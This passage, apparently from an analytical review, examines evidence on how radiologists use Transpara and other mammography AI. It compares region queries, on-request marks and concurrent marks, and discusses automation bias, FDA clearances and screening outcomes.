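Readers had either all three kinds of output or none, so the study did not test queries alone, or the marks and category without queries. Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues do not report how often readers clicked, so the results do not show whether readers queried every doubtful area or hardly used the function.

Reading times suggest that the categories and automatic marks influenced readers. With Transpara, readers spent 11% less time on examinations in categories 1 to 5 and 2% more on those in categories 6 to 10. A low category or the absence of marks could reassure a reader straight away, whereas a query has no effect until the reader finds something to click on.

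The researchers estimate from these two figures that Transpara would shorten reading by about 4.5% in ordinary screening, where each group makes up half of the examinations. But a fall of 11% in one group and a rise of only 2% in the other are hard to reconcile with the 2% rise in average reading time across the whole set.

The results by lesion type also don't suggest that queries caused the improvement. The AUC rose by about 0.02 both for soft-tissue lesions, where queries should be most useful, and for calcifications, most of which the software marked automatically. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference between the two lesion types. Half of the radiologists used Transpara on a separate tablet, which probably made clicking less convenient, and their AUC also rose by about 0.02.

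*Can radiologists improve their breast cancer detection in mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Mordang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper, is probably an early report of the same experiment. Seven radiologists read 240 examinations, and their AUC also rose from 0.87 to 0.89 (p = 0.043). The numbers of cancers, unnecessary recalls and normal examinations match the 2019 study exactly. That study tested 14 radiologists at two centres, with half using each type of screen, so the seven were probably half of the 14. The conference abstract mentions only one way of using Transpara, clicking on an area to see its score, which could give the impression that queries alone were tested.

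If so, simple subtraction gives approximate results for the other half:

| | Seven readers in the 2018 paper | Other seven readers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% to 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Specificity | 73% to 78% | 81% to 80% |

Under this interpretation, the improvement in specificity came entirely from one group, whose members had recalled more healthy women to begin with. Transpara may have helped them dismiss harmless findings that the other group already dismissed without it.

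### Who paid for the research

ScreenPoint funded the 2019 study, supplied the software and employed two of the authors, including the first author. The authors without ties to the company controlled the data, and investigators at the Nijmegen hospital were responsible for the statistics. They could publish if they first reported the results to ScreenPoint. They also worked closely with Karssemeijer, who was the company's chief executive and a professor in their department. He also co-authored the 2018 conference paper.

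These arrangements may have affected which questions the researchers asked, though they do not make the results wrong. ScreenPoint used the same study to support its FDA application, which mainly required a significant increase in the AUC with the whole product. A company in that position has little reason to pay for a larger study to find out which function is responsible for the increase, since the study might show that one of them is unnecessary.

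Much of the later research on Transpara, including the 2025 eye-tracking study in Nijmegen, is also linked to its maker or to the hospital where it originated.

### Clicking through a stack of slices

A query has an additional use in tomosynthesis, which divides each view of the breast into thin slices. The median compressed breast in the 2019 study was 57 millimetres thick, which would produce nearly 60 images per view with slices one millimetre apart, or more than 200 for the usual four views. A lesion may be clear in only a few slices, and the reader cannot see a mark on those slices without scrolling to them.

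Tomosynthesis systems can combine the slices into a synthetic mammogram, a flat image that resembles an ordinary mammogram. According to MedImaging's *AI-Driven Software Assists Radiologists in Reading Exams* (2018), when the reader clicked on a suspicious region in this image, Transpara's tomosynthesis version jumped to the relevant slice in both views, marked the lesion there and displayed its score.

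A query can save time in tomosynthesis, where the reader has to find the right slice anyway and a click can bring it up. In a flat mammogram, it is an extra step that gives only the software's opinion. The click could also help with recognition errors, apparently the main reason for missed masses in tomosynthesis, by keeping on screen a slice that the reader might otherwise have scrolled past.

However, this shortcut works only if the reader notices something on the summary image, where overlapping tissue can hide a lesion as it does in an ordinary mammogram. A reader who jumps between suspicious regions without scrolling through the whole stack could miss a cancer visible only in the slices.

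ScreenPoint submitted a reader study of tomosynthesis to the FDA for Transpara 1.6, the next major version. According to the summary on Innolitics, 18 American radiologists read 240 examinations, of which 65 showed cancer, 65 benign lesions and 110 were normal. With Transpara, their average AUC, calculated for each breast separately, rose from 0.833 to 0.863 (p = 0.0025), and they read faster.

This increase of 0.030 is larger than the 0.020 in the 2019 study, but the two studies used different readers, cases and versions of the software. All the tomosynthesis examinations came from one manufacturer's machines. As before, the study compared the whole product with no software, so it does not show whether jumping to a slice improved accuracy or saved time.

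### Whether current versions still offer queries

ScreenPoint's FDA documents show when region queries disappeared from its description of the product:

| Version | FDA clearance | How the document describes region scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | November 2018 | Shown when the reader queries a region |
| 1.5 | December 2019 | Shown when the reader queries a region |
| 1.6 | March 2020 | Available at any time during reading; no mention of queries |
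| 2.1 | November 2024 | Displayed with each finding; no mention of queries |

The description of version 1.5 on Innolitics repeats the 2018 wording almost exactly. Three months later, the document for version 1.6 listed marks, region scores and links between the two views. It left the design of the display to the makers of radiologists' workstations, whereas ScreenPoint's earlier product had included its own optional viewer. The summary for version 1.7, also on Innolitics, lists the same functions as version 1.6.

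The FDA (2024) document for version 2.1 likewise assigns the display to other companies. The FDA cleared another submission for this version in August 2026, but the public record, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, does not describe how the results appear. ScreenPoint Medical's product page, *Transpara® Detection*, presents three examination-level categories (low, intermediate and elevated) and marks on suspicious regions as the main features. It does not mention clicking on a region to reveal a score.

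Region queries are therefore no longer a documented function of Transpara. A workstation could still hide the marks until the reader clicks on them, because it receives the location and score of each finding. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), which tested version 1.7.1, still uses the function's name when it calls the region score an "interactive decision support score".

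But a query added to a recent version would do less than the original, which could reveal regions not suspicious enough for an ordinary mark. In the 2025 paper, the researchers could not obtain a numerical score for any region that Transpara rated 42 or lower, and the software marked at most two lesions per breast. ScreenPoint also leaves examinations in the low category unmarked. A click could therefore reveal only marks that the workstation might have displayed anyway. Queries would hide these marks from readers who did not ask for them, but would not provide a second opinion on less suspicious regions.

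Better algorithms may have made this second layer less valuable. In ScreenPoint's tests of version 2.1, the software located 97.4% of cancers on ordinary mammograms at a specificity of 70%, and 80.8% at a specificity of 97%. If a single threshold includes nearly all the cancers the software can detect, a more sensitive query can reveal few others. The function may also have disappeared simply because ScreenPoint left the display to workstation makers, but the company's documents give no reason.

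The most recent experiments in Nijmegen, including the 2026 comparison of display methods, tested on-request display, not region queries.

### When screening readers see the marks

The 2024 FDA document allows radiologists to use Transpara before, during or after their own reading, and states that "it is up to the users to decide". One clinic might therefore show the marks as soon as the examination opens, while another with the same version might tell its radiologists to finish their own assessment first.

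The screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, introduced Transpara 1.7 in March 2021 and chose to show its marks to both radiologists reading each examination. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist thought it necessary. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,998 women screened in the first year of use with the same number from the year before, matched for age, breast density and type of examination.

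| Result | Year before Transpara | First year with Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 70 (5.8 per 1,000) | 108 (9.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 10.6% | 14.6% |

This improvement is not evidence for region queries, because the software highlighted its findings automatically. How much of the improvement was due to Transpara is also uncertain. The comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Women who had postponed screening might have had more cancers by the following year. However, the average size of the cancers fell from 20.6 to 16.4 millimetres, which is evidence against this explanation because delays should have produced larger tumours. One of the five authors worked for ScreenPoint, but the others controlled the data, and the study had no outside funding.

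Double reading could lose some of its value if both radiologists see the same output and dismiss the same unmarked cancer. The Córdoba results cannot show such cases, because the researchers counted women as free of cancer if they were not recalled. Only one of the 108 detected cancers was among the 7,917 women in the low category, but that count excludes any cancer both readers dismissed. Finding out whether any were missed would require following the women until their next screening.

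This matters because ScreenPoint encourages radiologists to read low-category examinations quickly. On its product page, the company advertises up to 26% less reading time for these examinations and a 99.97% probability that a woman in this category does not have cancer. At the Dutch detection rate, about 99.3% of all screened women have no cancer that screening finds, so the 99.97% is less impressive than it sounds. If 700 of every 1,000 women are in the low category, it corresponds to about 0.2 cancers among them, or 3% of the seven that screening would find. Detecting those few cancers depends on a radiologist searching carefully when the software has given no reason to.

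## The 2026 study of marks on request against marks shown at once

Gommers, Verboom, Broeders and Sechopoulos tested whether radiologists using Transpara do better when its marks stay hidden until the radiologist presses a button. The Nijmegen group presented the study in Vancouver in February 2026 and published it in the conference proceedings, *Medical Imaging 2026*. In the group's 2013 experiment, region queries had improved on unaided reading. In the 2026 study, hiding the marks made no measurable difference to accuracy. With either display, radiologists did better with AI when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

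### Three readings of each examination

Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations three times, once without AI, once with on-request display and once with concurrent display. Eight of them had worked in breast imaging for more than ten years, and their median workload was 10,000 screening examinations a year. Half of the examinations contained cancer. As in the group's 2025 eye-tracking study, the on-request sessions showed Transpara's category for the whole examination immediately and hid the marks and scores behind a button. In the concurrent sessions, the category, marks and scores all appeared immediately.

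Transpara 2.1 marks regions that score at least 43 out of 100. The highest-scoring region also determines the examination's category: low below 43, intermediate from 43 to 74, and elevated from 75. The researchers counted the software as wrong when a cancer scored below 43 or a normal examination scored 43 or more. They deliberately included many such examinations, 48 of the 150, to see how far readers would follow the software's mistakes.

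Each radiologist completed the three sessions in a random order, at least 18 days apart. Remembering an image could therefore help a radiologist in any of the conditions, unlike in the earlier eye-tracking studies in Nijmegen and Nottingham.

| Measurement | Without AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUC, 102 examinations the AI got right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
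| AUC, 48 examinations the AI got wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, all | 73.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Specificity, all | 73.6% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| Reading time per examination | 32 s | 35 s | 35 s |

Because the study compared three conditions, the researchers required a p value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The overall gains in AUC with AI were not significant at this threshold (p = 0.04 on request and p = 0.06 with marks at once). The gains where the AI was right were significant (p < 0.001 for both), as were the losses where it was wrong (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002). The two displays did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

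### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Experienced radiologists reading without AI had an AUC of 0.383, which is worse than guessing. This strange result comes from the way the researchers grouped the examinations.

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen cancer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal examination. Among the 48 examinations that the software got wrong, every cancer scored below 43 and every normal examination scored 43 or more. The software therefore ranked every pair in the wrong order, so its AUC in this group was 0. In the other 102 examinations, it ranked every pair correctly, so its AUC was 1.

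Radiologists and software respond to some of the same features, so a faint cancer with a low software score may also look harmless to a radiologist, and a harmless density that the software marks may also look suspicious. Without AI, the radiologists recalled about 40% of the normal examinations in the group of 48 but only 27% of the cancers, which is worse than recalling women at random.

The mammograms that are difficult for radiologists and those that are difficult for AI overlap only partly. For *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) could choose mammograms that were easy for radiologists but difficult for an AI model, and others with the opposite pattern. A typical unaided reader in Nottingham had found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. The cancers that Transpara missed were much harder for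 people, so the radiologists had fewer correct decisions that could change to wrong ones.

Splitting the examinations in this way also makes part of the result inevitable, because any radiologist who gives the software's opinion some weight will move towards an AUC of 1 in the first group and towards 0 in the second. The drop from 0.383 to about 0.22 shows that the software influenced the radiologists, but not that they trusted it too much. Even a radiologist who gave the software the right amount of weight would do worse on examinations chosen because it was wrong.

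Whether the influence is worthwhile depends on how often the software errs in practice. In this set, the large drop barely affected the overall AUC, because the software got both examinations wrong in only about 6% of the possible pairs of a cancer and a normal examination.

### How many cancers the software missed

For screening, the most important readings are those in which the software gives a cancer a low score. The paper does not report how many of the 48 examinations were cancers, but its averages imply the number. If *c* of the 75 cancers scored below 43, the overall sensitivity without AI must be the weighted average of the sensitivities in the two groups:

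73.3 = [(75 − c) × 79.6 + c × 27.2] / 75

c = 75 × (79.6 − 73.3) / (79.6 − 27.2) = 9.0

The figures for both AI conditions also give nine. The same calculation with specificity gives 39 normal examinations that scored too high, for the expected total of 48. Multiplying each count by nine, the number of radiologists, gives the number of readings in each group, and applying the published percentages to those readings gives the number of correct decisions. All the counts below are derived this way.

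| Type of examination | Readings per condition | Correct without AI | Correct with marks on request | Correct with marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, scored 43 or more | 594 | 473 | 498 | 480 |
| Cancer, scored below 43 | 81 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Normal, scored below 43 | 324 | 286 | 306 | 306 |
| Normal, scored 43 or more | 351 | 211 | 199 | 201 |

The second row is the study's best evidence for hiding the marks until the radiologist asks for them. When the software had missed a cancer, radiologists recalled it in 22 readings without AI (27.2%), 16 with marks on request (19.8%) and 10 with marks shown at once (12.3%). Taken at face value, showing marks only on request halved the loss relative to reading without AI, from 12 detections to 6.

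The difference between the two displays had a P value of 0.058. A rough calculation from that value gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 15 percentage points. The results are compatible with no benefit or with one large enough for readers to find about an additional one in seven of the cancers that the software misses.

Even this calculation may overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 81 readings involve only nine cancers. If six radiologists had recalled one of these cancers with marks on request and missed it with marks shown at once, that one examination could account for the entire difference.

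The first row is another reason for caution. When the marks were on request, radiologists also recalled more of the cancers that the software had scored correctly, by 498 readings to 480 (p = 0.25). Automation bias should not cause that difference, because following the software would have led to the right decision. The 18-reading difference may be due to chance, and if it is, the six-reading difference could easily be too. However, the researchers classified examinations by score, so a cancer could count as correctly scored even if the mark was in the wrong place.

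With marks on request, sensitivity rose by 4.2 points for cancers that scored 43 or more and fell by 7.4 points for the others. By the break-even rule from the British and Dutch studies of visible marks, this display would raise overall sensitivity only if the software gave more than 64% of cancers a score of at least 43. With marks shown at once, the gain was 1.2 points and the loss 14.9, so the threshold would be 93%. In this set, 88% of cancers scored 43 or more. But none of these four changes was statistically significant, and modest shifts in any of them would change the thresholds substantially.

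### What the button could hide

Unlike a region query, the button revealed every mark, so a radiologist could press it before searching and see almost the same screen as in the concurrent condition. The paper does not report how often or how soon the radiologists pressed it.

A more serious limitation is that all nine cancers scored below 43, so Transpara put them in the low category and placed no marks on them. In both AI conditions, the radiologist saw a low rating and an unmarked mammogram. The only difference was that one screen had a button, and pressing it would have revealed no marks.

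For these cancers, the study compared two displays that gave radiologists the same information. If on-request display helped, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps because radiologists who have to ask for marks get into the habit of searching more carefully in every examination. That would be a different effect from the one usually claimed for hiding marks.

In the 39 normal examinations with false marks, the button could hide those marks until the radiologists asked for them. The radiologists made about 152 false recalls in these examinations with marks on request and 150 with marks shown at once, so hiding the marks does not appear to have reduced false recalls. An intermediate or elevated category would have told them that there was at least one mark, which gave them a good reason to press the button.

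With a region query and no visible category, false marks would have appeared only where the radiologist clicked, and nothing would have suggested that the nine cancers were low-risk until the radiologist asked about them.

### The effect of a category that is always visible

The examination-level category is itself a form of unrequested advice, even though it does not direct the eyes to a particular place.

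Other experiments confirm that an overall rating can sway radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists suggested categories from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram is. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the study found that radiologists who use AI support may develop automation bias, which can make their readings less accurate.

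Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested whether delaying the AI rating helps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a similar AI rating, which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it appeared before they had decided, and changed their assessment to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it appeared after an initial reading.

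These percentages measure slightly different things. The first may include cases where the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas the second is meant to count only correct first impressions that the radiologist abandoned. Still, a third is a high rate for radiologists who had already reached a conclusion, and it suggests that withholding a rating until after the search would not be enough to protect the final decision. However, the altered ratings were only one category away from the originals, and many such changes might not affect whether a woman is recalled.

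In the same study, the rates were much lower, 17.8% and 17.2%, when radiologists used heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI's rating. They always used the heatmaps in their last session, so greater familiarity with the images or the AI may explain part of the improvement. If the heatmaps helped, a rating may do more harm when radiologists cannot see what it is based on. They cannot see this for Transpara's low category, which comes without marks.

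Drew and colleagues had a similar explanation for why students overlooked targets that CAD had not marked. AuntMinnie reports that they suggested people who expect software to mark most targets demand stronger evidence before reporting an unmarked one. A low rating could likewise make readers demand stronger evidence before reporting anything in the whole examination.

Trusting a low rating usually makes sense in ordinary screening, where only about 3 in 10,000 women in the low category have cancer, according to ScreenPoint's figures. In the 2026 study, nine of the 45 examinations in that category contained cancer, or one in five. Low ratings were therefore wrong far more often in the study than they are in ordinary screening, although the study may give a fair idea of what happens to a hard-to-see cancer when the rating is wrong.

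Withholding the rating when it is unreliable could reduce the risk. RSNA reports that the Nijmegen researchers are developing methods to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists would see its results only when they were likely to help. This could protect against missed cancers when the AI is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. Radiologists might also learn that a missing rating means a difficult examination.

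Gommers and colleagues call for a study that initially hides the category as well as the marks. They also recorded the radiologists' eye movements in the 2026 sessions and planned to analyse them next. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported in 2025 that the work would include eye tracking, partly to study how radiologists search when the AI is uncertain. The eye-tracking results do not seem to have been published yet.

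Those recordings could show whether the AI's category and the request button changed how radiologists searched, which the accuracy figures don't measure. If radiologists covered less of the breast in low-category examinations under both AI conditions than without AI, the category probably cut their search short. If they searched more thoroughly in the on-request sessions even when there were no marks to reveal, the button may have encouraged a habit of careful searching, which could explain the difference in the nine missed cancers.

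### Advice on demand in other tasks

A study outside radiology is a clearer test of hiding all the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had not recognised the main source of carbohydrates.

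Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In the on-demand design, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they gave their own answer and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, participants who were shown its advice at once picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The three other designs together raised the figure to 27%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. They also reduced how often people chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI, from 64% to 48%.

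Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, but that does not mean they were equally effective. Most of the improvement may have come from making people answer first or wait, so these results do not isolate the effect of the button.

Across all the questions, participants identified the right ingredient about as often with the designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the suggestion was right was about 67% with the designs and 72% with immediate advice. People who were less easily misled by bad advice also seem to have made less use of good advice.

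Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar trade-off when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In their first experiment, 80 participants judged 160 pairs of faces, half with the AI's verdict already on screen and half with the option to request it. The verdicts were right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but people followed the advice more when they had asked for it.

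That finding is some evidence against the idea that people examine advice more critically when they have requested it. People probably ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when they are most likely to accept it. Du-Crow's participants had also accepted most of the false regions that their clicks revealed.

In a second experiment, participants could request a percentage giving the AI's estimate of how similar the faces were. They relied on the percentage less when it was available on request than when it was visible from the start. A graded score may let people use their own judgement more than a plain verdict does, which would favour region queries that show a suspicion score. However, the percentages were no more helpful overall than the verdicts.

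The method can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. Three versions of the method did not reduce the influence of the recommendations on those judgements.

The Nijmegen result fits this mixed record, but the study did not directly repeat any of these experiments. Participants in the meal and face studies saw nothing from the AI until they asked, while the radiologists always saw the category. The radiologists were also experts at a task they perform thousands of times a year, and may have had firmer opinions of their own to weigh against the software's.

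### What radiologists prefer

Before the Nijmegen study tested the idea, American radiologists had favoured seeing marks late. Hendrix and colleagues invited 150 radiologists to a survey that asked them to choose between hypothetical AI tools with different features, and 66 responded. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that they preferred marks to appear after they had completed their own review, with a probability of 92.5%. That figure presumably comes from a statistical model of their choices and is not the share who voted for this option.

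The arrangement they preferred resembles the prompts of early CAD more than an optional button that the radiologist can press at any time. The arrangement also affects whether radiologists use AI at all. According to the abstract of the survey, *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation*, 26% to 33% of respondents were enthusiastic about AI but would be put off by a tool whose features did not suit them.

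People do not reliably prefer the designs that best protect them from error. In the meal experiment, participants handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The Nijmegen radiologists had similar accuracy and took the same time with both displays, so their preferences did not conflict with their performance, as far as the study could measure. When that is the case, a clinic can reasonably let its radiologists choose.

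All nine radiologists in the 2026 study wanted to use AI. Two preferred to see everything at once, and seven preferred to request the marks. Of those seven, four wanted to see the category immediately, and three wanted to request the category too, an option the study did not offer.

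## Cancers the reader never asks about

A region query, unlike the button in the 2026 study, cannot alert a radiologist to a cancer they have overlooked. The Nijmegen researchers counted their readers' clicks in 2010, and the counts are a first indication of how often a correct finding stays hidden.

### What nine readers left hidden

Of the 587 regions that a click could reveal, 41 lay on a cancer. According to *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers on average neither queried nor reported 5 of these 41 (12.2%). The average was 6.5 for radiologists and 3.8 for non-radiologists. About half of the false regions, 274 of 546, also stayed hidden.

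| Reader | False regions opened | Correct regions opened | Correct, reported without a query | Correct, neither queried nor reported | Time per examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologist 1 | 253 | 37 | 2 | 2 | 112 s |
| Non-radiologist 2 | 302 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 68 s |
| Non-radiologist 3 | 295 | 35 | 2 | 4 | 130 s |
| Non-radiologist 4 | 463 | 37 | 1 | 3 | 146 s |
| Non-radiologist 5 | 169 | 27 | 7 | 7 | 35 s |
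| Radiologist 6 | 150 | 26 | 7 | 8 | 59 s |
| Radiologist 7 | 227 | 35 | 0 | 6 | 71 s |
| Radiologist 8 | 181 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 73 s |
| Radiologist 9 | 406 | 38 | 0 | 3 | 89 s |

Radiologist 6 queried 176 regions and left eight correct ones unqueried, while Radiologist 9 queried 444 and left three. Querying more regions seems to protect against omissions, but Radiologist 9 queried 256 more false regions than Radiologist 6 to cover five more correct ones, or about 51 for each. The other readers fit the same pattern, although careful readers may both query more and notice more.

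Even the most selective reader, Radiologist 6, opened 150 false regions. The average reader opened 272, and Radiologist 9 opened 406. A prompting system set to the usual 0.5 false marks per image would have displayed about 145 on the study's 290 images. Because the researchers had lowered the display threshold, readers saw at least as many false regions as they would have with ordinary prompting, even though the regions were hidden at first, but they saw them only where they had chosen to look.

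Clicking also takes time. Radiologist 9 was the slowest of the four radiologists and Radiologist 6 the fastest. Non-radiologist 5 came closest to screening pace, at 35 seconds per examination, and never clicked on seven correct regions. Radiologists working at that pace might leave more than the average of five unclicked.

### Why 12.2% is not the share of cancers overlooked

The counts do not support the Nijmegen researchers' conclusion that readers overlooked "at most 12.2% of the cancers". The 41 correct regions belonged to 33 cancers, because the software had marked some cancers in both views. The five untouched regions could therefore mean five overlooked cancers out of 33, or 15%. The number could be lower if some of these regions lay on the same cancer or the reader had found the cancer in the other view.

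The software had no region at the remaining seven cancers, so a reader could overlook one of these without affecting the count. If every reader had overlooked all seven, the average number overlooked would be 12 of 40 cancers, or 30%, and the average for the radiologists would be 34%.

A reader may instead have seen an unqueried cancer and dismissed it. This would be a decision error. Someone who is sure that a mass is benign has no reason to ask about it, so a query can correct such an error only if the reader has some doubt. Eye tracking would be needed to distinguish these cases from search errors, because click counts cannot.

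A click also doesn't prove that the reader had noticed anything. Radiologist 9 opened 74% of the false regions, and clicking that widely would probably have uncovered many of the correct ones by chance. The instructions also encouraged clicking, because readers had to mark at least one finding in every examination unless it was obviously normal. In screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists would have less reason to click.

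Clinical evidence confirms that prompts can mark cancers that readers would not query. In *Computer-aided detection in full-field digital mammography* (2010), CAD marked 78% of all malignancies, including five that the readers had not identified as suspicious. Such marks help only if the reader believes them, however, and the software increased false positives without improving the readers' overall sensitivity.

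### When a click reveals nothing

A reader who does click on a cancer may get no response. The 2010 workstation showed nothing if the software had found nothing there, if the region scored below the display threshold, or if the click landed beside the region. The reader could not tell which had happened.

Suppose, as an invented example, that readers click on 100 doubtful places, 20 of which are cancers, and the software returns a finding for 80% of the cancers and 30% of the harmless places. It will return nothing for 4 cancers and 56 harmless places. The chance of cancer at one of these 60 places is about 7%, down from 20% before the click. An empty response is therefore a reason to be less worried, but not enough to treat the place as normal.

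For faint cancers, even that much reassurance may be unjustified. Ciatto and colleagues found that CAD marked 10 of the 11 interval cancers that reviewers judged to have been clearly missed, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. If the software in the example also detected only 25% of the cancers, clicking on 15 cancers and 56 harmless places would return nothing. The chance of cancer at one of those places would be 15 in 71, or 21%, about the same as before the click. Current software is better than it was in 2003, but it probably still does worse on faint cancers, the ones that also leave readers in doubt.

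No study seems to have measured how an empty response affects radiologists. The closest evidence comes from the Nottingham experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which median sensitivity for cancers without marks fell by 32 percentage points when readers used AI. If empty queries had the same effect on 7 of every 40 cancers, overall sensitivity would fall by 0.175 × 32, or 5.6 points. Prompts would probably leave a larger share of cancers unmarked, because they use a stricter threshold. False reassurance is therefore a stronger reason to avoid the software altogether than to choose prompts over queries.

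A workstation could reduce the ambiguity by showing the software's score even when it is low, or by showing how often the software misses lesions of that kind.

### How much better queries would have to be

Queries can make up for the cancers they leave hidden if they lead to better decisions about the cancers readers find. A simple model shows how large that improvement must be:

detection with prompts = s·r_p + (1 − s)·c·a

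detection with queries = s·r_q

- *s* is the share of cancers that the reader's own search finds.
- *r_p* and *r_q* are the shares of those cancers that the reader recalls with prompts and with queries.
- *c* is the share of the other cancers that the software marks.
- *a* is the share of those marks that the reader acts on.

The two designs detect equally many cancers when

r_q − r_p = (1 − s)·c·a / s.

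The 12.2% figure would imply that the reader's search finds roughly 88 of 100 cancers. If the software marks 80% of the other 12 and the reader acts on 30% of those marks, prompts add 2.9 cancers. To match that, queries must lead the reader to recall 2.9 more of the 88, an increase of 3.3 percentage points. If the search finds only 70, as in the worst case above, prompts add 7.2 cancers and queries must raise recall of the 70 by 10.3 percentage points.

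These inputs are illustrative. The 30% is based on the study in which radiologists ignored 71% of correct prompts. The 80% is close to the 33 of 40 cancers that the software detected in 2010, but at a threshold too lenient for prompting. The 80% may also be too high for cancers that readers overlook. In *Perception-driven IT-CADe analysis for the detection of masses in screening mammography* (Tourassi, Mazurowski and Krupinski, 2010), the software detected five of eight masses that readers had missed after a brief look or none at all. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that AI detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that radiologists missed but reviewers could see or suspect in retrospect. Those include cancers that the radiologists saw and dismissed.

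| Assumptions | Improvement needed if search finds 88% | Improvement needed if search finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks 80% of the rest, reader acts on 30% of marks | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Software marks only 30% of the rest | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Reader acts on 60% of marks | 6.5 points | 20.6 points |
| As in the first row, but prompts reduce the share found by 5 points | 0.7 points | 7.0 points |

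The last row covers the possibility that prompts make readers search less thoroughly. If readers using prompts recall 70% of the cancers they find, each cancer they no longer find reduces detections by 0.70, and later marks recover 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of a detection. A fall of 6.3 points from the starting value of 88% then cancels the whole advantage of prompts. If the software has marked none of the extra overlooked cancers, no prompt can recover them, and a fall of 4.1 points is enough. This is plausible, because readers are most likely to cut their search short where they see no marks.

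The model ignores false alarms, and nobody has measured all its inputs in the same group of readers. The 2013 comparison by Hupse and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it measured total detection, so cancers that readers never queried counted against the queries. Readers still did better with queries than unaided, but on average did no better with prompts, although only the queries came with scores.

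### Showing unqueried regions after the reading

As a remedy, the Nijmegen researchers suggested in 2010 that the workstation could display the most suspicious unqueried regions after the reader has finished. Readers would still do their first search without marks, and they would not have to review regions they had already considered. The researchers did not test this proposal.

Readers' clicks remove most of the cancers from the pool of regions. Among the regions that the average reader neither queried nor reported, false ones outnumbered correct ones by 274 to 5, or 55 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 at the start. A reader shown all of them would soon learn to dismiss them, so the workstation would need a much stricter threshold for this final check than for queries.

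Eisemann and colleagues tested a similar check on a large scale in German screening, though without region queries. Radiologists could use software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

At least one radiologist used the software to read the examinations of 260,739 women. It issued alerts for 2,233 of them, or one in 117. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group. Radiologists seem to trust rare alerts more than they trusted the prompts of early CAD.

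The share of correct alerts that radiologists accepted is not yet known, because the 1,156 rejected alerts still need two to three years of follow-up. If cancer is as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, the rejected alerts include about 219 cancers, and radiologists accepted 48% of the correct alerts. If cancer is rarer among the rejected alerts, as seems likely, radiologists accepted a larger share. In the model, a high acceptance rate favours prompts over queries alone, which strengthens the case for adding a final check to queries.

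Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them. Still, the 204 amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the adjusted detection rate was 1.0 per 1,000 higher with the software (6.7 compared with 5.7). Recalls did not increase. However, the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software and often switched to another viewer for the more suspicious ones. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but random assignment would have been more reliable.

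Radiologists' search before an alert was also not fully independent of the software, which tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening an examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of them used the software, and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither did. The lower rate could reflect false reassurance, but the groups were not comparable, and radiologists recalled slightly more of these women when they used the software. A final check by the software cannot help find such cancers, because it has already rated the examinations normal.

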